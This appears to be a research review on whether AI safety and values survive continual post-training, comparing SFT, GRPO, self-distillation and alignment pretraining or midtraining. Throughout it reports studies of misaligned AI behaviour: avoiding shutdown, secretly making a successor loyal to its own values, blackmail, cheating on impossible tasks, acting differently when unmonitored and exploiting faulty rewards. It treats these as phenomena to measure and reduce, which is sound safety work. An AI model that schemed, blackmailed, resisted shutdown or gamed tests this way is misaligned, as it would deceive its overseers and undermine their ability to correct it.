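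This may have affected OGPSA's results, because Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini's refusals with the most unsafe answers in their dataset. The refusals and unsafe answers could easily differ in length and in how likely the original model was to write them. Better-matched pairs might have caused less damage for the projection to prevent. Developers can also try to instill good behavior earlier, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports that doing so only marginally affected general ability.

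### Do two stages make a continual test?

Sun and colleagues train in sequence, with SFT followed by DPO, and report scores both for SFT alone and for the two stages together, which shows roughly what DPO added. But both stages teach safety from the same 10,000 examples, and together they take only about 310 updates at a batch size of 128. No new task follows, so the experiment tests whether general ability survives safety training, but not whether the safety gains survive further training.

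In Llama's second stage with OGPSA, average safety went from 80.1 to 80.0 and average ability from 48.7 to 47.9. Because neither average improved, the stage hardly counts as an additional round of continual post-training. A developer who required every round to improve safety would have stopped after SFT.

A longer sequence would raise a problem that the experiment could not reveal. OGPSA protects the model's current performance on the reference data, not its original performance. If the model loses some ability in one round, the next round starts from that lower level and OGPSA does not restore what was lost, whereas replay continues to train the old skill.

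The developer would also have to protect what the model learned in each earlier round, including earlier safety training. Each added direction can remove more of the next safety gradient. A model with billions of weights will not run out of directions, but most of the useful part of a new update may lie in directions already protected. In the two-weight example, protecting (0, 1) as well as (1, 0) would reduce the safety gradient to zero, and the model could learn nothing more.

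## Supervised or reinforcement learning: which forgets less over several rounds

Developers can add replay or gradient projection to a training method to reduce forgetting, but choosing a different method may also help. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that a model forgets less when it learns a new task through reinforcement learning than through SFT. Most of them measured ordinary skills, and there is less evidence on safety.

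### Seven tasks in a row

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, an automatic check gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, and training weights the answer by its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

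*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight vision-language model. The model learned seven tasks one after another, without replaying old examples. The table lists the tasks in training order and gives the percentage of correct answers on each after all seven. The last column is for a model trained with SFT on all seven tasks at once.

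| Task | Before training | SFT in sequence | GRPO in sequence | SFT on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Text in photographs | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| Photographs by blind people | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 64.5 |
| Everyday scenes | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Geometry | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Pathology images | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
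| Computer-generated scenes | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 57.5 |

Lai and colleagues report average forgetting of 10.4 points for SFT and 2.3 for GRPO. This average includes the last task, on which performance had no time to decline. Over the six earlier tasks, the average loss is about 12.1 points for SFT and 2.7 for GRPO.

GRPO clearly retained more, but it also learned less on some tasks. It raised the pathology score by 19.5 points, compared with 40.4 for SFT, and a model that learns less of a new task tends to disturb the old ones less. Training in sequence does not explain the loss in geometry, because SFT on all seven tasks together also roughly halved that score. GRPO without written reasoning reached only 23.8%, which suggests that the models got worse at geometry because they learned to answer without working through the problem.

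Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge exam in many subjects, showed a similar contrast, falling from 47.5% to 30.6% after sequential SFT but rising to 48.3% after GRPO. ReMax, another reinforcement learning method, did much worse than GRPO. Its MMLU-Pro score dropped to 35.4% when the model reasoned before answering, and its average over the seven tasks was 53.9%, about the same as SFT's 54.0%. These results therefore support GRPO more strongly than reinforcement learning in general.

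GRPO also caused less forgetting in smaller experiments. With a 3-billion-parameter model and three of the tasks, replaying old examples during SFT reduced forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8, while GRPO without replay lost 0.4. When the researchers trained a text-only model on school mathematics and then on medical exam questions, its final mathematics score was 71.3% with SFT and 84.2% with GRPO.

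Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for GRPO, so their comparison was not entirely even. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which lower learning rates helped SFT preserve general abilities. The SFT model might have forgotten less at a lower learning rate.

### Staying close to the starting model

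GRPO seems to forget less even without the penalty it often includes on KL divergence from an earlier model. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, the average over the seven tasks hardly changed (59.5% instead of 60.0%). The penalty was still useful, because without it training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it several times. The model trained without the penalty was also more likely to describe objects that were not in the picture.

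They attribute the retention to RL's selective updates. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt doesn't update the model. SFT pushes the model toward the reference answer every time, even if the model already answers well or has no chance of answering correctly.

One of Lai and colleagues' results fits this explanation poorly. Before GRPO began, they removed the prompts that the model could not answer at all, to save computation, and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those prompts contributed only noise, removing them should not have increased forgetting. Some of them may have become learnable later in training. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure interference between tasks directly.

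Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer another explanation: a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from those of the starting model. They measure this distance as

E[ KL(π₀‖π) ]

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and E is an average over prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate it without any examples of the old tasks.

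Many different models can solve a new task equally well, and some are much further from the starting model than others. Shenfeld and colleagues show this with a small network that has to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the network initially answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit with probability 0.4. Here are two ways to make it right 96% of the time:

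| Answer | Before | Reweighted | Trained to answer "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| "8" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| An odd digit | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Divergence from the starting network | 0 | 0.64 | 2.65 |

Reinforcement learning tends toward the reweighted solution because it starts from answers the network already gives and makes the successful ones more likely. SFT trains the network to match the labels, even when an equally good solution is closer to the starting network.

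In the digit experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R²) across both training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The relation was weaker, at 71%, but GRPO, used without a KL penalty, again preserved earlier abilities better than SFT. The researchers tried dozens of training settings for each method, so a single badly chosen learning rate cannot explain the difference.

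The strongest support for their account is that SFT with the right data can match or beat reinforcement learning at limiting forgetting. When they trained the small network on labels calculated to solve the task with the least possible divergence, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. A network trained by SFT on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning forgot about as little as the network that supplied the answers. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm. Language model developers cannot calculate the ideal labels, but they can approximate their effect. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay combined with a small KL penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, with no loss in learning.

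The relation between divergence and forgetting does not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Greater divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of how to follow instructions on a biomedical dataset. Each correlation is based on only six results, so the findings are a reason to be cautious about the relation but hardly refute it.

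### How correct examples can cause forgetting

The KL account predicts how much a model will forget, but not how learning correct answers makes it give wrong ones elsewhere. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers one answer, treating a model as a mixture with weight w on its old behavior and 1 − w on the new. If the two do not overlap and all the training examples show the new behavior, the part of the SFT loss that depends on w is

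−ln(1 − w)

The loss is 0.69 when w = 0.5 and reaches zero only when w = 0, so SFT on only new examples favors dropping the old behavior completely. In the same model, reinforcement learning retains the old behavior, partly because its target is defined to include some of that behavior.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) identifies a subtler cause. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a training set may consistently prefer one of them. SFT teaches this preference along with the answer, while a reward for correctness is the same for all three replies.

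They study a simple classifier that chooses between two meanings, each with several phrasings, and always gives the phrasing with the highest score. Its choice depends on the sign of

D = (score for meaning 1 − score for meaning 0) + (largest style bonus in 1 − largest style bonus in 0)

Suppose that meaning 1 is "yes", meaning 0 is "no", and the right answer to an old question is "no". The scores for meaning favor "no" by 0.5. Training on a new task has since greatly raised the model's score for the wording "Certainly", which adds 0.8 on this question, while the highest-scoring wording of "no" adds only 0.1. Then D = −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the model answers "Certainly". It has forgotten the right answer even though every example in the new task was correct.

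Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause forgetting even when the model began with no errors. Under the same conditions, a model trained by reinforcement learning makes no errors. They also simulated training on eight tasks in sequence. With 25 examples per task, reinforcement learning caused some forgetting too, but less than SFT at every learning rate they tried. In the idealized version of their theoretical model, which has no sampling noise, the difference disappears if the teacher has no preferred phrasing.

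The proof assumes that the model initially has no preferred phrasing, which is not true of a chat model, and that each answer is a single token. It also applies only to a limited period of training, because the errors under SFT vanish if training continues long enough with small steps. Still, the mechanism fits several results with real models. For example, the ordinary instructions that did the most damage to Llama 3.1 8B's refusals had very short answers, and answer length is more a matter of style than content.

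### Why widely used models forget less

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (ICLR 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage and found far less forgetting than most continual-learning studies report. This suggests that sequential training, which is how models are usually post-trained, is not always as destructive as it was for SFT in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

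The researchers counted individual questions instead of comparing averages. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, but 12 of its right answers have become wrong and 12 wrong ones have become right. The average shows no change, although the model has lost 12 answers. On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are lucky guesses that did not repeat. With k options and accuracies a before training and a′ after it, the researchers estimate the share lost through guessing as

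F_chance = (1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

For four options, this is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, so three of the 12 losses are probably due to chance and the other nine are real.

Turning a base model into an assistant caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10 to 20% of questions), with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training in reasoning gave similar results, along with large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less.

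Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap with continual-learning studies. Those studies usually train a model on one narrow task at a time, whereas developers of widely used models mix many subjects in each stage. Among models that started as finished assistants, the OpenThinker family, trained on a broad mixture, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained mainly on code, showed consistently high forgetting. But mixing helps only if the mixture is broad. In Lai and colleagues' study, training on seven visual tasks damaged the model's general knowledge even when it learned them together.

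The studies also measure different things. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* compares general knowledge before and after one stage, while Lai and colleagues followed newly learned skills through up to six later rounds. Some apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the test's format. Models trained on code sometimes put the right answer inside a program, or answered with a number when the test asked for a letter.

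The researchers saw similar forgetting with SFT and reinforcement learning, so they analyzed the two together when studying reasoning training. The models also differed in data, size and starting point, so this result does not contradict the controlled experiments, but it shows that other choices can matter as much as the training method. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that several DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

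### Fifteen aspects of alignment after one new task

None of this shows that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They took four finished Qwen and Llama assistants with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics (MATH) or programming (TACO) problems, using either SFT or GRPO with an automatic check (RLVR). They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, flattery, bias and the model's stated willingness to accept shutdown.

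Each method has 60 results, one for each of the four models on each of the 15 aspects, averaged over the two tasks. Elcock and colleagues counted a result as unchanged if they could show statistically that it was within five percentage points of the original.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Unchanged within 5 points | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
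| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

SFT caused about three times as much change on average. Its effects ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, with roughly equal numbers of improvements and losses. The largest changes were in safety, factuality and "controllability", the study's term for attitudes to correction, power and self-preservation. In the controllability tests, the model chooses between two written answers, so the results measure the preferences it expresses, not what it would do as an agent.

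RLVR produced only three clear changes, all in Llama 3.1 8B. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but more likely to invent facts.

Under SFT, much of the change came early. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. Some models became more prone to flattery and then partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues therefore doubt that stopping early would prevent much of the damage, although it often did for models trained on insecure code. Under RLVR, most measures stayed close to their starting values throughout.

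The researchers also added a KL penalty to SFT, with weight β, for two of the models. This comparison uses 112 more detailed results:

| Penalty weight β | Average size of change | Clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

A strong penalty halved the change, but it was still larger than with RLVR. The penalty reduced the model's improvements as well as its losses.

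Changes inside the models tended to accompany changes in behavior. For each concept, Elcock and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of examples, such as prompts that do and do not call for a refusal, and compared the distance between the averages before and after training:

ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

SFT often reduced this ratio below 1, so the model distinguished the two sets less sharply. For refusals, the change in the ratio correlated with the change in behavior (0.81). Computing the ratio takes little compute, so a developer could use it as a warning between full tests. For power-seeking, the correlation was even stronger but negative (−0.95), so a falling ratio does not always mean a model has become less safe.

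As in Lai and colleagues' study, SFT had the higher learning rate, by a factor of two or four depending on the task. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one training run. More importantly for continual post-training, Elcock and colleagues trained each model on only one new task before testing refusals, while Lai and colleagues trained for seven rounds but did not test refusals. Together, the studies make it plausible that reinforcement learning would preserve refusals over many rounds, but neither tested this.

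The reward must also be sound. Elcock and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit a faulty reward became deceptive or misaligned in other ways. Correct answers in mathematics are relatively easy to verify, but a reward for pleasing the user could train the model to flatter.

### A constitution that only the teacher sees

A training method that changes a model little preserves its faults along with its good behavior. For example, PPO barely shifted the models' opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. A developer who wants to teach new values therefore needs a stronger training signal, preferably one that still keeps the model close to its own way of answering.

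Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, tested one such method at Baseten, the parent company of Base Labs. They shortened and adapted the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, then tried to teach it to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, without showing the model the text.

The method is called on-policy self-distillation. The model in training, the student, answers a prompt in its own words. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, has the constitution in its prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training then uses a separate advantage for each token, proportional to

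Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.30 and the student gave it 0.10, the advantage is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 for the teacher and 0.20 for the student, it is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely.

GRPO would give every token in an answer the same advantage, even if only one sentence is bad. Self-distillation can penalize only that sentence. Its per-token advantage Aₜ, averaged over the student's own text, is the negative of KL(student‖teacher), so training brings the student closer to what the original model would say if it had just read the constitution.

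Kirkby and O'Neill compared five methods, using BeaverTails prompts about violence and privacy violations. They ran GRPO for 300 steps and self-distillation for 150. To see whether the constitution's principles carried over to other subjects, they tested the models on 50 nonsense questions from BullshitBench, where a good answer challenges the premise. One question is how to reorganize code review once developers accept every suggestion from an AI tool, given that they now accept 64% and the share is rising by 8 points a quarter.

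| Method | Text the model learns from | Feedback | Rejection of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Its own answers | Every token, from the teacher | Improved |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The teacher's answers | Every token, from the teacher | No improvement |
| GRPO | Its own answers | One score per answer, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No improvement |
| SFT with self-revision | Answers it revised using its own criticism | Every token of the final answer | No improvement |
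| SFT with outside criticism | Answers it revised using Sonnet's criticism | Every token of the final answer | No improvement |

On-policy self-distillation raised the small model to about the level of Gemini 3 Pro on this test. The most informative comparison is with off-policy self-distillation, which used the same teacher and constitution and differed only in the source of the answers. Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that the model needs both detailed feedback and training on its own answers.

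To check for needless refusals, they rewrote another 50 nonsense questions to make sense. The models trained with each method except SFT with Sonnet's criticism were similarly helpful on these questions and refused none.

The result is promising, but the evidence is limited. With 50 questions, the 95% margin on a rate near 50% is about 14 points either way. The experiment used one small model, and Baseten, which sells training services, published the results itself. GRPO and self-distillation also differed in who gave the feedback, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the token-by-token signal alone. Kirkby and O'Neill did not test a teacher given a different text instead of the constitution, so the improvement may not depend on the constitution's particular values. They report no results on harmful requests and do not claim to have fully taught the model constitutional values.

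### Self-distillation over four rounds

Baseten's experiment also ended after one round, so it does not show whether the new behavior would survive later training. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the task instead of a constitution. They compared SDPO with GRPO over four rounds of training, on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in that order.

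With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster at first, scoring 56.4% in mathematics and 65.7% in science after the stages that taught them, compared with 44.7% and 56.4% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so on-policy training alone is not enough to prevent forgetting.

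Wang and colleagues blame the same detailed feedback that makes self-distillation effective. If the teacher has an odd habit or makes an error, the student learns it at every token where it appears. Extending the feedback to the model's written reasoning improved tool use, where the reasoning was short and structured, but hurt performance in mathematics and science. Performance often fell most on tasks that were related to the training subject but too different to benefit from the training.

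A developer repeating Baseten's method would also have to choose a teacher for the next round. If the original model remains the teacher, it lacks the skills the student has since learned, and training may weaken them. If the developer updates the teacher toward the student, the teacher can pick up the student's mistakes and pass them back. When Wang and colleagues moved the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at every step, performance collapsed to near zero after the third round. In a single round of mathematics training, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%, but they do not report whether this would have prevented the collapse over several rounds.

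## Values taught before post-training: how long they last

All the methods described so far teach values or try to protect them during post-training. Some researchers instead put text about good behavior into pretraining or midtraining, while the model is still learning from plain documents. If fine-tuned models tend to drift back toward their pretrained behavior, as the theory of elasticity predicts, then values learned in pretraining should outlast those taught later. The evidence is mixed, and the results depend heavily on how researchers test the values and what training comes next.

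### Learning from text about AI

The internet has many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the text about AI.

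The models were tested on 4,174 questions, each about an AI in a difficult situation. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' written goals or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Each question offers one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action would be useful for many different goals, for instance because it lets the AI avoid being shut down.

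For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also generated about 2,800 training documents per question depicting an aligned AI and about as many depicting a misaligned one. The documents include made-up news articles, research papers and film plots. In each, an AI faces a similar choice, picks one action and explains why it rejected the other. The researchers used the remaining 1,503 questions, for which they generated no documents, to test whether the effect extends to new situations.

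The documents made up about 1% of the text in the models that received them throughout training. Other models saw them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which repeated midtraining data. One more model had nearly all text about AI filtered out. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, closely modeled on Olmo 3's. (The paper puts the number of preference pairs at 150,000 in one place and at 260,000 to 270,000 in others.)

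The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training are for models told they are an AI assistant, which is the closest match to how the base models were tested.

| What the model read about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | New questions: base model | New questions: after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (the control) | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
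| Almost nothing | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Aligned AIs, throughout training | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AIs, in midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Aligned AIs, at the very end | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout training | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned AIs, in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Misaligned AIs, at the very end | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |

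Training on documents about aligned AIs had a large effect, and much of that effect lasted through post-training. When the documents appeared throughout training, the model's advantage over the control was 35.5 points before post-training and 28.6 afterwards, so about four fifths remained. Adding the documents late changed the base model more, but post-training removed more of the effect. The advantage fell from 38.7 points to 20.8 when the documents appeared only in midtraining, and from 43.8 to 26.6 when they appeared at the very end.

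In absolute terms, though, these three models all got worse. The one trained on the documents last went from 0.9% misaligned choices to 14.4%. The researchers attribute such losses to Olmo 3's safety data, which teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests but contain little about deception or seeking power. This also explains why post-training barely improved the control. The experiment therefore shows that the values survived later training on mostly different subjects, which is an easier test than training that opposes them.

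Text about misaligned AIs had stranger effects. The model trained on it throughout ended up better than the control, at 26.8%, while the two trained on it late ended up slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behavior may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier to suppress in post-training. They have no firm explanation for the difference between the early and late versions, and they were able to do only one training run for each.

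The size of the advantage also depends on the prompt. Without any instruction about being an AI, the control made 34.9% misaligned choices and the best treated model 13.2%, a gap of 21.7 points. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, which did not have this treatment, scored 13.6% with the AI prompt, about the same as the best treated models. The comparison isn't controlled, because Olmo 3 7B had much more training of every kind, but developers can evidently get a low rate on this test in other ways.

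### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning afterwards

To see whether the models would drift back, the researchers trained them further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The misalignment rates, which the paper shows only in a graph, generally stayed at their post-training levels. The researchers report no sign of elasticity.

For most of the models in the table, this test could hardly have detected a return to pretrained behavior. The control had moved only from 44.7% to 41.0% in post-training, so even a complete return would have looked like a small fluctuation. The most informative case is the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AIs, because a return would have taken it from about 27% back to 51%. This did not happen, which is evidence against a strong form of elasticity. But the later training was mild, since the models had already been trained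 on the same multiple-choice questions in midtraining and on programming exercises in SFT.

Values taught before post-training did not protect the models from later fine-tuning on harmful data. All four main models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. One model, which had been trained on text about aligned AIs throughout, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

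Two other results suggest that the documents taught something fairly narrow. The documents lowered the base models' scores for manipulative and psychopathic traits on a personality test, but post-training removed most of that effect. Stories about kind AI companions, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI added, were much less effective than documents that resembled the test questions. The stories may have contained too little about AI, or it may be hard for a small model to generalize from a friendly character in a novel to a decision about designing its successor.

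### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same idea on a stronger model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The company made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another was trained on as many about misaligned AIs, and the third was made without this stage.

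All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the effect of the documents. The three models were about equally capable at the end.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the models still ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about aligned AIs first and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs last. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on questions that had no matching documents. All three models scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. OpenAI writes in its introduction that such effects "tend to disappear" after reasoning training, which is too strong a description of these results.

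OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including one for following the company's written rules for its models, one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and one for blackmail. The model trained on text about aligned AIs and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of them. The aligned-AI model did better on the blackmail test, but the misaligned-AI model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI also tested the models as agents, for example on whether they would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The average scores of all three models on these tests did not differ significantly.

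Both kinds of documents seem to have helped in chat. On every chat test, the two models trained on documents about AI did at least as well as the one that was not, and they did much better on blackmail and concern for well-being. A model that behaves better after training on stories about treacherous AIs can't simply be copying the AIs in them. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more prominent to the model, so it learned good behavior more easily in reinforcement learning. Alignment did improve during reinforcement learning on all the chat tests except blackmail, even though none of the rewards were for safety.

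This is a good reason to include two controls, one trained on no extra text and one trained on text about the opposite values. With only the first, OpenAI would have seen an improvement on blackmail and might have attributed all of it to the good examples.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies all measured answers to questions close to the documents, and they agree that the values were still detectable there after later training. Their results differ on how the models behave in conversations or as agents, but *Alignment Pretraining* offers little evidence for that comparison because its models were too weak for realistic tests with software tools.

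The effect on the shared questions may differ in size for several reasons. OpenAI's models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while the smaller models only named a letter. A model that reasons before answering may work out which action is acceptable, whatever answer it would otherwise have given. OpenAI's control also already scored high, which left less room for improvement.

Another possible explanation is the amount of text. The most durable effect in *Alignment Pretraining* came from about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, sixteen times the 340 million that OpenAI used. OpenAI says that 340 million may be too few. But 500 million tokens in midtraining left a 21-point advantage in the smaller model, so the absolute number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

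Finally, the later training differed. *Alignment Pretraining* used imitation and preference data, including safety examples, but no reinforcement learning. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning and included no safety training. Earlier experiments found that reinforcement learning on mathematics disturbs a model's alignment less than SFT does, so one might have expected the values to last longer in OpenAI's study. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

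A model that correctly answers questions about an imaginary successor, but deceives users as often as before, has not become much safer. OpenAI also says that training on text about AI tests may make a model better at detecting when it is being tested, which would raise its scores without changing how it behaves in use.

### A constitution in midtraining

A later study, from 2026, found an effect on blackmail that lasted through two further rounds. Desiree Cho, a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, led the work, according to the university's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*. Two of her co-authors, Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard of Geodesic Research, had also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*.

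Cho and colleagues used the base version of Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution, rather than stories about AIs making decisions. They mixed these documents evenly with good-quality pretraining text.

They also tested whether the form of the documents matters. They picked out 40 values from the constitution and turned the description of each into a vector, so that values with similar descriptions had vectors pointing in similar directions. The centrality of value i is its average similarity to the other 39,

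cᵢ = (1/39) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The researchers then sorted the values into four groups by average centrality, from core ethical values (0.632) to honesty and related values (0.578). They trained two models on documents about these values starting with the most central group, and two on the documents in random order. In each pair, one model's documents included an AI's reasoning about its decision, and the other's were the same documents with the reasoning removed. A fifth model, the control, was trained only on the ordinary text.

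The researchers' total of 394 million tokens for the collection includes both versions of the documents, 257.6 million with the reasoning and 136.8 million without it.

All five models were tested first after midtraining, then after SFT, and finally after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table compares the average of the four treated models with the control.

| Test | After midtraining | After SFT | After mathematics |
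|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 18.5 points less | 18.7 points less | 17.5 points less |
| Questions about the trained values | Better | Better | Better |
| New questions about AI safety | Better | Better | Better |
| Behaving the same when unmonitored | Better | Advantage lost | Advantage lost |
| Holding to a value under pressure from the user | Better | Advantage lost | Advantage lost |
| Resolving conflicts between values | Better | Advantage lost | Advantage lost |

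The blackmail result is the most striking, because the test puts the model in a realistic situation and the advantage from midtraining hardly changed. However, all five models blackmailed more after SFT. The gap between the treated models and the control grew by only 0.2 points, so their rates must have risen by almost the same amount. Cho and colleagues write that midtraining blunted the tendency that SFT had instilled, but these figures suggest that it gave the treated models a lower starting rate and did almost nothing to limit the increase.

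The model therefore remained safer than the control after ordinary SFT, but was less safe than it had been before. Before releasing such a model, a developer would want to know why SFT had made it more likely to blackmail people, and whether the final blackmail rate was acceptable.

The losses in the lower half of the table matter as much as the gains. Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents taught the models what to do by default, and that resisting a persistent user or choosing between two good principles is harder. A model may be able to state a value and act on it when nothing conflicts with it, yet abandon it when a user argues. People most need a model to keep to its values in these harder situations.

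Neither the order of the documents nor the added reasoning made a lasting difference. The four groups of values had very similar centrality scores, so the ordering may have been too weak to matter. The models given reasoning were trained on nearly twice as much text but did no better overall. Right after midtraining, they were more inclined to follow instructions when an ethically better option was available. Scores in general knowledge, common sense and mathematics were no lower than the control's.

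The researchers are cautious in their claims because their post-training was orders of magnitude smaller than the largest open runs and included SFT but no DPO. They also did not train a model on the same constitutional content through SFT, so teaching the values later might have produced just as large a gain. The study also lacks a control model trained on text about AI but not about the constitution. OpenAI found that even stories of misaligned AIs reduced blackmail, so it is hard to say how much of the 18 points came from Anthropic's particular values.

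### Explaining a value before demonstrating it

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, makes one of the missing comparisons. It uses documents about values to prepare a model for fine-tuning, not to replace it. A model spec describes how a model should behave, much like a constitution. The researchers first train a model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on examples of the behavior.

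This order is used because examples alone can support several different lessons. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie might learn that affordable things are better, that American things are better, or only that cream cheese is good. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, one set explaining these preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

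This experiment is relevant to Base Labs' plan because it is one of the few in which researchers deliberately gave a model pro-American values. It also shows how easily the same training data can lead to different values.

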